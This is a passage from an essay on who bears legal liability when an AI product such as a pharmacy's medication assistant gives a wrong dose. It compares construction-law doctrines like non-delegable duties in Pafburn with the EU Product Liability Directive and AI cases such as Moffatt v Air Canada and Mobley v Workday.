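The injured patient would probably prefer to sue one company for the whole $2,000,000 and let it collect from its suppliers. Ordinary negligence law often doesn't allow that, because each company answers only for its own carelessness. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, and in construction some of those exceptions make the firm in charge of the job liable for the whole loss.

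### The ordinary rule and its exceptions

An employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. In England, Australia and the United States, it doesn't normally extend to independent contractors, who run their own businesses and decide how to do the job. If a shop hires an outside electrician who wires a socket badly, a customer who gets a shock normally has to sue the electrician. The shop is liable only if it was careless too, perhaps because it hired someone with no qualifications or ignored sparks coming from the socket.

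By the same logic, a pharmacy chain that bought its assistant from a reputable integrator and tested it sensibly would not be liable in negligence for the integrator's mistake.

The main exceptions are non-delegable duties, whose holder can delegate the work but not the responsibility. The High Court of Australia explained in *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* (2024) that the holder has to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, so choosing a good contractor isn't enough. Employers owe a duty like this to their staff, and many American states impose one on people who order inherently dangerous work, such as blasting.

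In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court recognised another duty that a body cannot escape by hiring a contractor. A schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, and the court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. She was vulnerable and in the authority's care, and she had no say in whom it used. The authority had also handed over part of the job it had taken on, which was teaching her. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the English Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to the owner of a dental practice who used self-employed dentists.

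A pharmacy chain's patient seems to be in a fairly similar position. The patient relies on the chain, doesn't choose who builds its AI assistant, and wants advice about medicines, which is central to a pharmacy's job. An English court might therefore hold the chain liable for an integrator's carelessness.

Even a company that must answer for everyone's work is liable for negligence only if someone in the chain was careless. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't itself be negligent. If the integrator, the fine-tuner and the developer all took reasonable care and the assistant still gave a wrong dose, there is no negligence for the company to answer for.

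The chain could also argue that it bought a tool and didn't delegate a task. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip flew off a badly made steel tool and injured a worker's eye. His employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and the House of Lords held that the employer wasn't liable for the manufacturer's negligence. Parliament reversed this in 1969, so an employer in Great Britain is now liable to an employee injured by defective work equipment if the defect is a third party's fault, even if nobody can identify the third party. Not having to identify who was at fault would be very useful to someone injured by an AI product, but the statute protects only employees.

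### *Pafburn* and the apartment block in North Sydney

*Pafburn* shows how far a legislature can extend the idea of a non-delegable duty. Madarina, a property developer, owned land in North Sydney and hired Pafburn, a builder, to put up an apartment building there. Pafburn was also Madarina's only shareholder. The owners corporation, which represents the apartment owners and holds the common parts of the building, later sued both companies over alleged defects.

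It relied on New South Wales's Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020. The state passed the Act after serious structural damage forced residents out of two Sydney apartment towers, Opal Tower in 2018 and Mascot Towers in 2019. Buyers of defective apartments had few options at the time. In 2014 the High Court had held that the builder of a block of serviced apartments owed later owners no duty of care over hidden defects. The cost of fixing a defective building is pure economic loss, which courts are reluctant to compensate in negligence cases.

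Section 37 of the 2020 Act changed this by requiring anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects. They owe this duty to the current owner of the land and every later owner. Construction work includes designing, supplying building products, and supervising or coordinating other people's work. Under section 39, a person who owes the duty "is not entitled to delegate" it. Section 40 prevents the parties from contracting out of it.

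Pafburn and Madarina responded that if there were defects, others had helped to cause them. They named the waterproofing subcontractors, the suppliers and installers of the aluminium cladding, the architect, the certifier and the local council. This defence could have saved them a lot of money, because New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002 applies proportionate liability to economic loss and property damage, which means each wrongdoer pays only its own share.

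Suppose the repairs cost $2,000,000 and a court finds the waterproofer 60 per cent responsible, but the waterproofer is insolvent. Under proportionate liability, the apartment owners can recover at most $800,000 from everyone else and must cover the other $1,200,000 themselves. If the head contractor answers for everyone's work, it pays the owners the full $2,000,000, including the waterproofer's share.

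The High Court ruled for the owners corporation by four judges to three. The majority relied mainly on section 5Q of the Civil Liability Act, under which a court must determine the extent of a defendant's liability for breaching a non-delegable duty as if the defendant were vicariously liable for whoever did the work. A vicariously liable defendant can't use proportionate liability to reduce what it owes. An employer, for example, can't owe less by blaming its own employee. Section 39 of the 2020 Act made the duty non-delegable, so Pafburn and Madarina couldn't reduce their liability by blaming a subcontractor. Nor could they reduce it by blaming the certifier or the council, because on the companies' own account they had entrusted the tasks to those bodies.

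A firm is responsible for the work it took on, so one that builds or supervises the whole building is responsible for all of it, while a plumber is responsible only for the plumbing. The firm that pays can still bring claims against the others. The ruling came before any trial, so it settled only which defences the companies could use. The owners corporation still had to prove that someone's carelessness had caused its loss.

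The three dissenting judges, Gordon, Edelman and Steward, thought a firm "carries out" only the work it does itself or through an agent. On their reading, a head contractor that supervises a job must supervise it carefully and can't pass that duty to anyone else, but it doesn't have to answer for the electrician's work. They pointed out that another part of the Act makes it an offence for unregistered people to carry out certain specialist work. If hiring a specialist counted as carrying out the work, an unregistered head contractor would commit an offence by hiring one. The majority answered that the criminal provisions apply only to the people they specify.

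The dissenters also found it odd that a head contractor with no expertise in plumbing should pay for the mistake of a plumber it had chosen carefully. They expected Parliament to say so clearly if it wanted to raise builders' costs and insurance premiums that much. Companies that deploy AI could make nearly the same complaint about models they don't understand.

### The 2026 Act in New South Wales

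New South Wales has since passed a statute to replace the 2020 Act. The NSW Parliament's *Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026* (2026), as the government introduced it, kept the duty of care and the bans on delegating it and contracting out of it, in almost the same words. Chanthivong (2026), the state's building minister, told Parliament that the bill "seeks to uphold the existing operation, application and interpretation of the duty".

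The Opposition planned amendments to the duty. In his reply to the debate, Chanthivong (2026) acknowledged "strong but divergent views" and argued for proper consultation before any major change to a rule the High Court had laid down. BN Law's *Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026* lists the "alleged imbalance" that *Pafburn* created among the problems the bill does not address.

Hales, Sundercombe and Boswell (2026) report in *NSW Parliament passed Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Bill 2026* that the duty survived the bill's passage in substantially the same form. They say Parliament apparently meant to keep the *Pafburn* reading, and Riddell and Lam (2026), in *NSW’s Building Bill 2026*, had also thought proportionate liability unlikely to apply. The Act received assent on 14 August 2026, but according to Master Builders NSW's *NSW building law reforms* (2026), its main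 provisions must wait for regulations, on which consultation runs into 2027. The 2020 Act applies until those provisions start.

### New York's scaffold law

New York has a harsher rule that covers a much narrower range of accidents. Section 240(1) of its Labor Law requires owners and contractors to provide ladders, scaffolds, hoists and similar equipment that properly protect people working at height. If a worker falls because the equipment was inadequate, the owner and the head contractor are liable, even if a subcontractor employed the worker and supplied the equipment. It doesn't matter whether they supervised the work or ever visited the site.

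The apartment owners in Sydney had to prove that someone on the job was careless, but a worker in New York has to prove only that the lack of proper protection caused the injury. The worker's own carelessness doesn't reduce the damages, though the defendants win if the worker was the sole cause of the accident. In *Blake v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2003), the state's highest court rejected a claim by a man whose extension ladder had slid down while he was on it. The ladder was sound, and he had probably forgotten to lock it.

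Owners of one- and two-family homes are exempt unless they direct or control the work, because ordinary homeowners wouldn't know they needed insurance against this kind of liability. A similar rule for AI might exempt an independent pharmacy that switches on a ready-made assistant, but not a national chain.

Section 240(1) is easier to defend than a general rule that owners must pay for every accident, because it covers a specific danger with a well-known precaution. A legislature could write a comparable rule for AI systems that send dosages to patients without a pharmacist's check. A rule for "harm caused by AI" would be much harder to write, because nobody could name a precaution equivalent to the scaffold.

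### The EU's rules on defective products

The EU has chosen strict liability for a far wider range of harms. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. An AI assistant that first went on sale in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

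The new directive covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving a defect in an AI model could still be very hard, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

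Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use. A business that loses money because its AI system misread an invoice gets nothing. *Pafburn* was about this kind of purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for a defective component if it was integrated within the manufacturer's control, which includes integration the manufacturer merely authorised. The integrator is the most likely manufacturer of the medication assistant, so it would have to compensate the patient even if the error came from the developer's model. The component's maker can also be liable, as the next section explains.

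The pharmacy chain might also count as a manufacturer, depending on how it presents the assistant. The definition covers a company that has a product designed for it or that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name or trademark on the product. A chain that offers the assistant under the integrator's brand would probably be only a distributor. It would then be liable if the patient couldn't identify a responsible company in the EU and asked the chain for one, and the chain didn't name such a company or its own supplier within a month.

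As in *Pafburn*, the liable company can't reduce what it owes the injured person by naming others. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can exclude or limit a company's liability to the injured person. If the assistant's terms of use include a promise not to sue, the patient can ignore it. A prominent warning might still help the integrator a little, because courts consider how a company presents a product when deciding how safe it should be.

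The integrator's best defence may be that a wrong dose is bad information, not a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. An injured reader sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that someone else wrote, whereas the assistant's software produces the advice. The patient's argument seems stronger, since the assistant's whole function is to give correct answers about medicines.

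The directive also doesn't give the patient a claim by itself. The patient would sue under the national laws that implement it, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Some patients may therefore wait longer than others for the new rules.

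### Blaming the AI

A company might blame the AI system itself instead of a supplier. The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers, and the chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply after booking. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused. The tribunal understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

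The decision doesn't bind other courts. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should take the same approach in general and treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable if a human doctor working for it gives dangerous advice. If using AI let the company avoid that liability, it would have an extra reason to replace the doctor.

California has put part of this into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, what was foreseeable and the fault of other people or companies. In the case of the wrong dose, the pharmacy chain couldn't tell a Californian court that the assistant acted on its own, but it could say that the fine-tuner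 used bad data. That is almost the reverse of *Pafburn*, where the defendants couldn't reduce their liability by naming the other firms.

A German court rejected a similar excuse from Google. When people searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI summary wrongly linked the publisher to subscription traps and other shady practices. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it could be liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. In a judgment dated 28 May, the regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for search engines and hosts.

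PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons: the summaries use their own wording, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves. That may be the most useful part for the patient, because an integrator would want to argue that the patient should have read the leaflet.

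The ruling is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Google both runs the search engine and supplies the AI behind the summaries, so the court didn't have to choose between a developer and a deployer.

### Who should be the AI product's head contractor?

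A legislature that wanted a *Pafburn* rule for AI would have to make that choice.

The pharmacy chain is an obvious candidate because it is closest to the patient, who knows its name. It holds the patient's records, decided to offer an assistant for questions that a pharmacist used to answer, and could immediately have a pharmacist check the answers without asking anyone upstream. If the developer had to answer for every use of its model, it would pay for the chain's decision to do without a pharmacist, and it might ban all medical uses, including good ones.

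On the other hand, the chain can't repair the model. If the wrong figure came from the original training, the developer can correct it at the source, which would help every other pharmacy's patients too. A large developer can also afford $2,000,000 much more easily than a small integrator. The developer often keeps control of the model after the sale, too. The New South Wales duty covers people with "substantive control" over construction work, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers has far more control over it than the chain does.

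A company's wealth is a weak reason to make it answer for everyone else's work. The claim against Pafburn and Madarina was that they had built or supervised the whole building, and it didn't depend on their wealth. The integrator resembles a head contractor because it promises the medication assistant, while the developer sells only a general-purpose model. The integrator could also test the finished product before selling it, and the EU directive will usually make it liable too. But it may be a small company with few assets and little influence over the developer.

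Liability in *Pafburn* and *Woodland* didn't depend on being able to judge the work, which bears on whether it is fair to make a deployer answer for a model it can't inspect. A builder can watch the subcontractor work, reject a bad weld and hold back payment, while the pharmacy chain can do none of this with the developer. The dissenters in *Pafburn* objected that many head contractors have no expertise in the trades they hire, but their view did not prevail. In *Woodland*, the education authority was responsible because it had taken charge of a child, whether or not it knew anything about lifeguarding.

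The chain can also check the assistant without looking inside the model. It could ask the assistant a few thousand dosage questions with known answers before launch and repeat them regularly. This would catch a wrong dose for a common drug but would probably miss an error that appears only for an underweight patient who takes two other medicines, and testing can't cover every combination.

The stronger objection is that a deployer may be unable to recover what it pays. A head contractor can pursue the waterproofer and the architect, usually under contracts whose terms it helped set. A pharmacy chain might pay the patient $2,000,000 and then discover that its contract limits its claim against the integrator to a year's fees. Making deployers fully liable is much easier to justify if they can recover the money from whichever company made the mistake.

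A legislature can also make more than one company liable. In New South Wales, the property developer and the head contractor can each be liable for the whole building, while each trade is liable for its own part. A similar law for AI could make the chain and the integrator each liable to the patient in full, and the model developer liable for faults in the model. It could exempt very small deployers, as New York exempts homeowners. The patient could then sue whichever company had the money, without first finding out which company trained what.

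## When the person harmed can sue a supplier further up the chain

The integrator in the medication case may be a small company with no money, and the pharmacy chain may have a good defence. The patient would then want to sue the developer, which has no contract with the patient and may not know that the assistant exists. Courts allow some claims like this and reject others, depending largely on whether the claimant was injured or only lost money.

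### Why a building's buyer often can't sue a subcontractor

In 1970 a man named Murphy bought a new house in Brentwood, in the east of England. The house stood on a concrete raft over filled ground, and the local council had approved the raft's design even though the calculations were wrong. Eleven years later the walls cracked and a gas pipe broke. Murphy sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have been worth in good condition, and sued the council.

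In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the homeowner, Murphy. Nobody had been injured, and the damage was to the house itself. The judges classed Murphy's loss as pure economic loss, since he owned a house worth less than he had paid for it. They thought complaints about quality belonged in contract law, because otherwise a builder would in effect guarantee its work to every later owner without agreeing to do so or charging for it.

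Suppose the buyer of an English office block discovers that a subcontractor installed the wrong cable. The buyer cannot sue the subcontractor in contract because of privity, or recover the cost of rewiring in negligence because of *Murphy*. If the cable starts a fire that burns a visitor, the visitor can sue. The odd result is that an owner who finds the defect early can have a weaker claim than someone hurt by it later.

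One exception is the Defective Premises Act 1972, under which firms that work on a new home in England or Wales owe a duty to its later owners. Another is *Junior Books v Veitchi* (1982), a Scottish case in which the House of Lords let a factory owner sue a nominated flooring subcontractor directly over a bad floor, partly because the owner had relied on that firm's skill. Later courts have treated the case as almost unique. If courts would still follow it, it might help a pharmacy chain sue the supplier of a model that the chain told its integrator to use.

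Colorado's courts reach a similar result for businesses by different reasoning. In *BRW v. Dufficy & Sons* (2004), a steel subcontractor on a Denver bridge project sued the city's engineer and an inspection firm, claiming that their carelessness had driven up its costs. It had no contract with either. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because the firms were all linked by a network of contracts, and each could have bargained for protection or turned the job down. A year later the same court let homeowners sue subcontractors for negligence, because firms that build homes owe buyers a duty of care that doesn't depend on any contract.

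None of this stops the injured patient from suing the developer, so the rules matter more to the companies. If the pharmacy chain withdraws the assistant and pays pharmacists to recheck 40,000 old answers, it suffers pure economic loss, and courts in England and Colorado would probably both tell it to rely on its contract with the integrator. Colorado's reasoning seems weaker for AI, because an integrator that clicked to accept a developer's standard terms had little chance to bargain.

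### Collateral warranties

English construction lawyers fill the gap with more contracts. In a collateral warranty, a subcontractor, designer or head contractor promises someone outside its main contract, usually the building's buyer, tenant or lender, that it has done its work as that contract requires. If the wiring is bad, the buyer can sue the electrician for the cost of replacing it, even if nobody was hurt. Parties can get much the same result by naming the buyer in the subcontract as someone who can enforce it.

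The warranty normally gives the buyer no better terms than the electrician's own client had. If the subcontract limits the electrician's liability to £1 million, the warranty usually does too. A lender may also ask for step-in rights, which let it take over the contract if the property developer runs out of money. Someone has to collect these documents, preferably before the final payment, because a subcontractor that has been paid in full has little reason to sign them.

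An AI equivalent would be a short agreement between the developer and the pharmacy chain. The developer might promise that it tested the model as its documentation describes, and that it will tell the chain about known faults in dosage answers. A developer with thousands of integrators is unlikely to negotiate with each of their customers. It could publish one standard promise for deployers in medicine, much as roofing manufacturers issue standard guarantees, but it would need a commercial reason.

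A court sometimes finds a promise of this kind without a formal document. In *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951), a paint manufacturer assured the owners of an English pier that its paint would last at least seven years. The owners told their contractor to buy it, but the paint lasted only about three months. Although the manufacturer had sold the paint to the contractor, the court held that it had also made an enforceable promise to the owners, who had chosen the paint because of that assurance. If a developer's sales team tells a pharmacy chain that its model is reliable on dosages, and the pharmacy chain then requires the integrator to use it, the pharmacy chain could try the same argument. The developer would cite any written terms about accuracy in its defence.

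### The manufacturers behind the cladding on Grenfell Tower

Several companies can stand between a manufacturer and the people who live with its product. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, builders had covered the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic made the panels and sold them to CEP, which cut and folded them into shape. CEP supplied Harley, the cladding subcontractor. Harley worked for Rydon, the head contractor, and Rydon worked for the organisation that managed the tower for the local council. The residents had no contract with Arconic, CEP, Harley or Rydon.

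The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic had test results showing that its panels performed much worse in a fire when folded into cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, and it concealed the danger from the market. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test and did not mention them in its marketing. Kingspan used a single test of a complete wall system to sell its insulation for tall buildings generally.

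Arconic has denied selling an unsafe product. Kingspan has pointed out that its insulation made up only about 5 per cent of the total at Grenfell and that it didn't know anyone was using it there. The inquiry also criticised the architect, the head contractor and the cladding subcontractor, who each thought that checking the fire safety of the materials was mainly someone else's job. The companies behind a medication assistant could easily make the same mistake if the integrator assumed that the developer had tested dosage answers and the developer assumed that the integrator would.

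The bereaved, survivors and residents could bring ordinary claims for deaths and injuries. In 2023 about 900 of them settled with a group of companies and public bodies, including Arconic, for around £150 million. People who owned flats in other towers with dangerous cladding had the same kind of loss as Murphy. Their buildings hadn't burned, but they faced enormous repair bills and couldn't sell their flats.

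Parliament responded with sections 147 to 151 of the Building Safety Act 2022, which let people with a legal interest in a home claim directly against the maker or seller of a construction product. The claimant has to show four things:

- The company broke a rule on construction products, made a misleading statement when marketing the product, or manufactured a product that was inherently defective.
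- Someone installed the product in the building.
- The building or the home was unfit to live in when the work finished.
- The company's conduct was a cause of that unfitness, though it needn't have been the only one.

The company can then owe damages for economic loss as well as injury. In England and Wales, claimants have 15 years to sue over new work and 30 years over cladding that predates the Act, so some can use the Act to sue over buildings finished in the 1990s.

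The part about misleading statements would be the most useful to copy for AI. Developers publish test results for their models, and a pharmacy chain has to take them largely on trust. A law like this could let the chain recover its costs if a developer concealed a bad result on medical questions. However, "unfit to live in" is a fairly clear test for a flat, and the legislature would need an equally clear one for software, such as "unfit for a use the developer advertised".

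### The American rule on component parts

For over a century, injured people in the United States have been able to sue manufacturers they never dealt with. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a driver who had bought his car from a dealer sued the carmaker. Another company had sold Buick the wheel that collapsed. The component-parts doctrine now addresses questions such as whether the driver could have sued the wheel's maker.

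Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law that courts can choose whether to adopt, makes a component seller liable for injury or property damage if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that merely sells a sound component is not liable just because the buyer put it in a defective product.

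DuPont benefited from this rule in the 1990s. It sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont had warned Vitek that it didn't make Teflon for medical use, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 1996. Teflon was good for many other purposes, and Vitek had chosen to use it in jaw implants. But winning lawsuits was expensive, and some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Congress gave suppliers extra protection in 1998.

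A foundation model developer would argue that its model is like Teflon, a product with thousands of uses, and that the integrator chose a dangerous one. The patient's best reply is that the Teflon behaved as it normally does, while a model that states a false dosage is itself defective. That is persuasive if the model gives the wrong dosage every time, but less so if it is right 999 times in 1,000, because every model makes some mistakes and someone has to decide how many make it defective.

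The second route depends on how much the developer helped. Sending engineers to design the dosage feature is probably substantial participation, but only taking payment and answering requests over an API probably isn't. This gives a cautious developer a reason not to send engineers, even where their help would make the assistant safer.

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Botero Arcila (2025) uses the law on components and raw materials to propose five factors for AI cases: the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system is used, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far each company took part in the outcome. In the medication case, the first two factors point to the developer if the wrong figure came from the original training, and to the chain if the chain entered the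 wrong weight. A developer whose usage policy has a paragraph on medical advice can hardly claim that it did not foresee medical use.

These factors fit AI better than the two rules in the *Restatement* because they don't require a court to distinguish the component from the finished product, which is difficult when a fine-tuner has altered the model. But their results are much harder to predict, and a developer could read all five factors and still not know whether to buy more insurance.

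Sharkey is more confident that existing law will apply to developers. Courts extend the reasons for product liability to component suppliers, so a developer that disclaims responsibility for other companies' products may still be liable for a defective component. Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning it to make abusive images. This may stretch the case too far, because the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without being fine-tuned on abusive images.

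### Negligence and its critics

A patient who can't prove a defect might still prove carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for claims against foundation model developers in the United States. Product liability developed for goods sold to consumers, and it fits awkwardly when a company publishes a model's weights, gives a few customers private access, or uses the model internally. Negligence can cover all of these. It also takes more account of benefits to people who never pay the developer. If a developer had to pay for every harmful use of its model, however careful it had been, it might hold back a model that would do far more good than harm.

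The patient would have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done differently, which is difficult because most of the evidence is inside the company. This is one reason Sharkey prefers product liability, which focuses on the product instead of the developer's "often-opaque practices". The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises a more basic doubt about whether there is a negligent way to release a system that can do so many kinds of mental work.

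Ramakrishnan would address the problem of proof by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model clearly falls short of the safe performance people legitimately expect, or does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A badly wrong dose might qualify. The patient would still have trouble in a long chain, because the malfunction might come from the integrator's outdated leaflet rather than the developer's model. Ramakrishnan would also let people claim for economic or emotional harm when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would exclude an ordinary dosage mistake.

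Others want liability without proof of carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the flexibility of the common law at a Senate hearing in September but encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the present rules are inadequate.

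Ramakrishnan accepts that lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating dangers, whichever rule courts choose, because any written findings could become evidence for the next claimant. This is a serious problem when society depends on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given Europe common rules to help with proof in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, which, as Mozilla (2025) points out, leaves businesses and consumers with different rules in 27 countries. Botero Arcila wrote a separate report for Mozilla on what could replace the directive. According to The Living Library's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, the report proposes that companies along the chain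 share liability where they were at fault, with a lighter burden of proof for claimants, and stricter rules in some cases.

### Google and Workday in court

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the component rule against a large AI company. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the app, its two founders (both former Google engineers) and Google. She alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and supplied computing infrastructure.

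In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge was willing to treat the app as a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because she had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

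The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. No trial tested them, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The ruling therefore shows little more than that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive the first attempt to have it dismissed. Garcia also alleged a much closer relationship than an ordinary API sale. The developer in the medication case would argue that it had never met the integrator or trained its founders.

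In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant instead used discrimination law to sue a supplier. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and got none. He sued Workday, not the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because Mobley alleged that they had delegated to its software the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

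In May 2025 the judge provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. The group could be huge. Workday's tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to the company's own filings as quoted by AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability. The case had not gone to trial by early 2026, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

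Mobley could sue the supplier because American employment statutes expressly cover an employer's agents. The patient has no such statute. A court might still give the agency reasoning some weight, since the pharmacy chain gave the assistant a task that a pharmacist used to do. It would apply more easily to the integrator than to the developer, which may not have known that a pharmacy was involved.

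### When the fault is in somebody else's plans

A supplier may admit that its work caused the harm but argue that it only did what the customer asked. American construction law has accepted a version of this defense since *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and the government's plans required him to reroute a sewer first. He built the new section exactly as the plans showed. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst it and flooded the site. A connecting sewer contained a dam that the plans didn't show, and the dam had forced the water back.

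The US Supreme Court held that the government was responsible. An owner that gives a builder detailed plans implicitly promises that they will work, and general clauses requiring the builder to inspect the site and check the plans don't cancel that promise. This protects a builder that follows instructions on how to do the work, but not normally one that promised a result and chose its own method. A builder that notices an obvious mistake generally has to mention it.

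English law doesn't automatically imply a promise like this. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed and built foundations for two offshore wind farms, using an international standard that the owner had specified. An error in one of the standard's equations made a critical joint in the foundations look about ten times stronger than it was. The UK Supreme Court still made the contractor pay the €26.25 million repair cost, because the contract also required a design that would last 20 years.

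Under Article 8(1)(b) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component is liable to the injured person if the component was integrated into a product within the product manufacturer's control and made that product defective. The manufacturer remains liable as well. Under the Directive's version of the component maker's defence, in Article 11(1)(f), the component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the manufacturer gave it.

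*Spearin* mainly determines whether the owner or the builder bears a loss. Article 11(1)(f) gives a component maker a defence against the injured person, who then has to claim against the integrator. The defence also covers a mistake in the overall design, even if the component maker never received an instruction, so it suits a foundation model developer that nobody gave plans to.

Both rules give sensible results for the fine-tuner. Suppose the integrator sent it a table of dosages and told it to train the model on those exact figures. If the table was wrong, the fine-tuner resembles Spearin and can also rely on Article 11(1)(f). If the integrator only asked for a model that answers dosage questions accurately, the fine-tuner chose its own data and neither rule protects it. If the table recommended a hundred times the normal dose, the mistake might be obvious enough that an American court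 would expect the fine-tuner to report it.

The developer's position depends on where the error began:

- If the integrator connected the assistant to an outdated leaflet, the defect lies in the assistant's design and the developer should escape.
- If the chain entered the wrong weight for the patient, the model may have worked properly and the developer has a good case that its component wasn't defective.
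- If the model learned a wrong figure in its original training, *Spearin* is irrelevant and Article 11(1)(f) is a struggle. The developer could argue that sending dosages to patients without a pharmacist's check was a design mistake, but the false figure would still be its own.

Two of these causes could also combine. The model might be unreliable on children's doses, and the integrator might have configured it always to answer. Article 11(1)(f) has no rule for a defect that is only partly attributable to the finished product's design. The developer has to prove the defence, so a court that can't separate the causes should probably reject it.

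A model offered over an API seems to count as a component under the directive, though its developer might argue that it only answers requests and doesn't supply a component. The directive's definition includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one or more of its functions, and an assistant can't answer anything without its model. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* discusses this reading and reports an objection from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform that a model's features depend on how people use it. That is also true of ordinary products such as kitchen knives, and the directive already lets courts consider foreseeable use when they decide whether a product is defective.

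The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby therefore isn't liable under it, but an integrator that builds the model into a commercial product can't use the student's exemption. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient may also be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Article 11(1)(e) allows a defendant to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this will be difficult for wrong dosages because it is well known in the industry that language models sometimes make up figures.

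### Losses the EU directive leaves out

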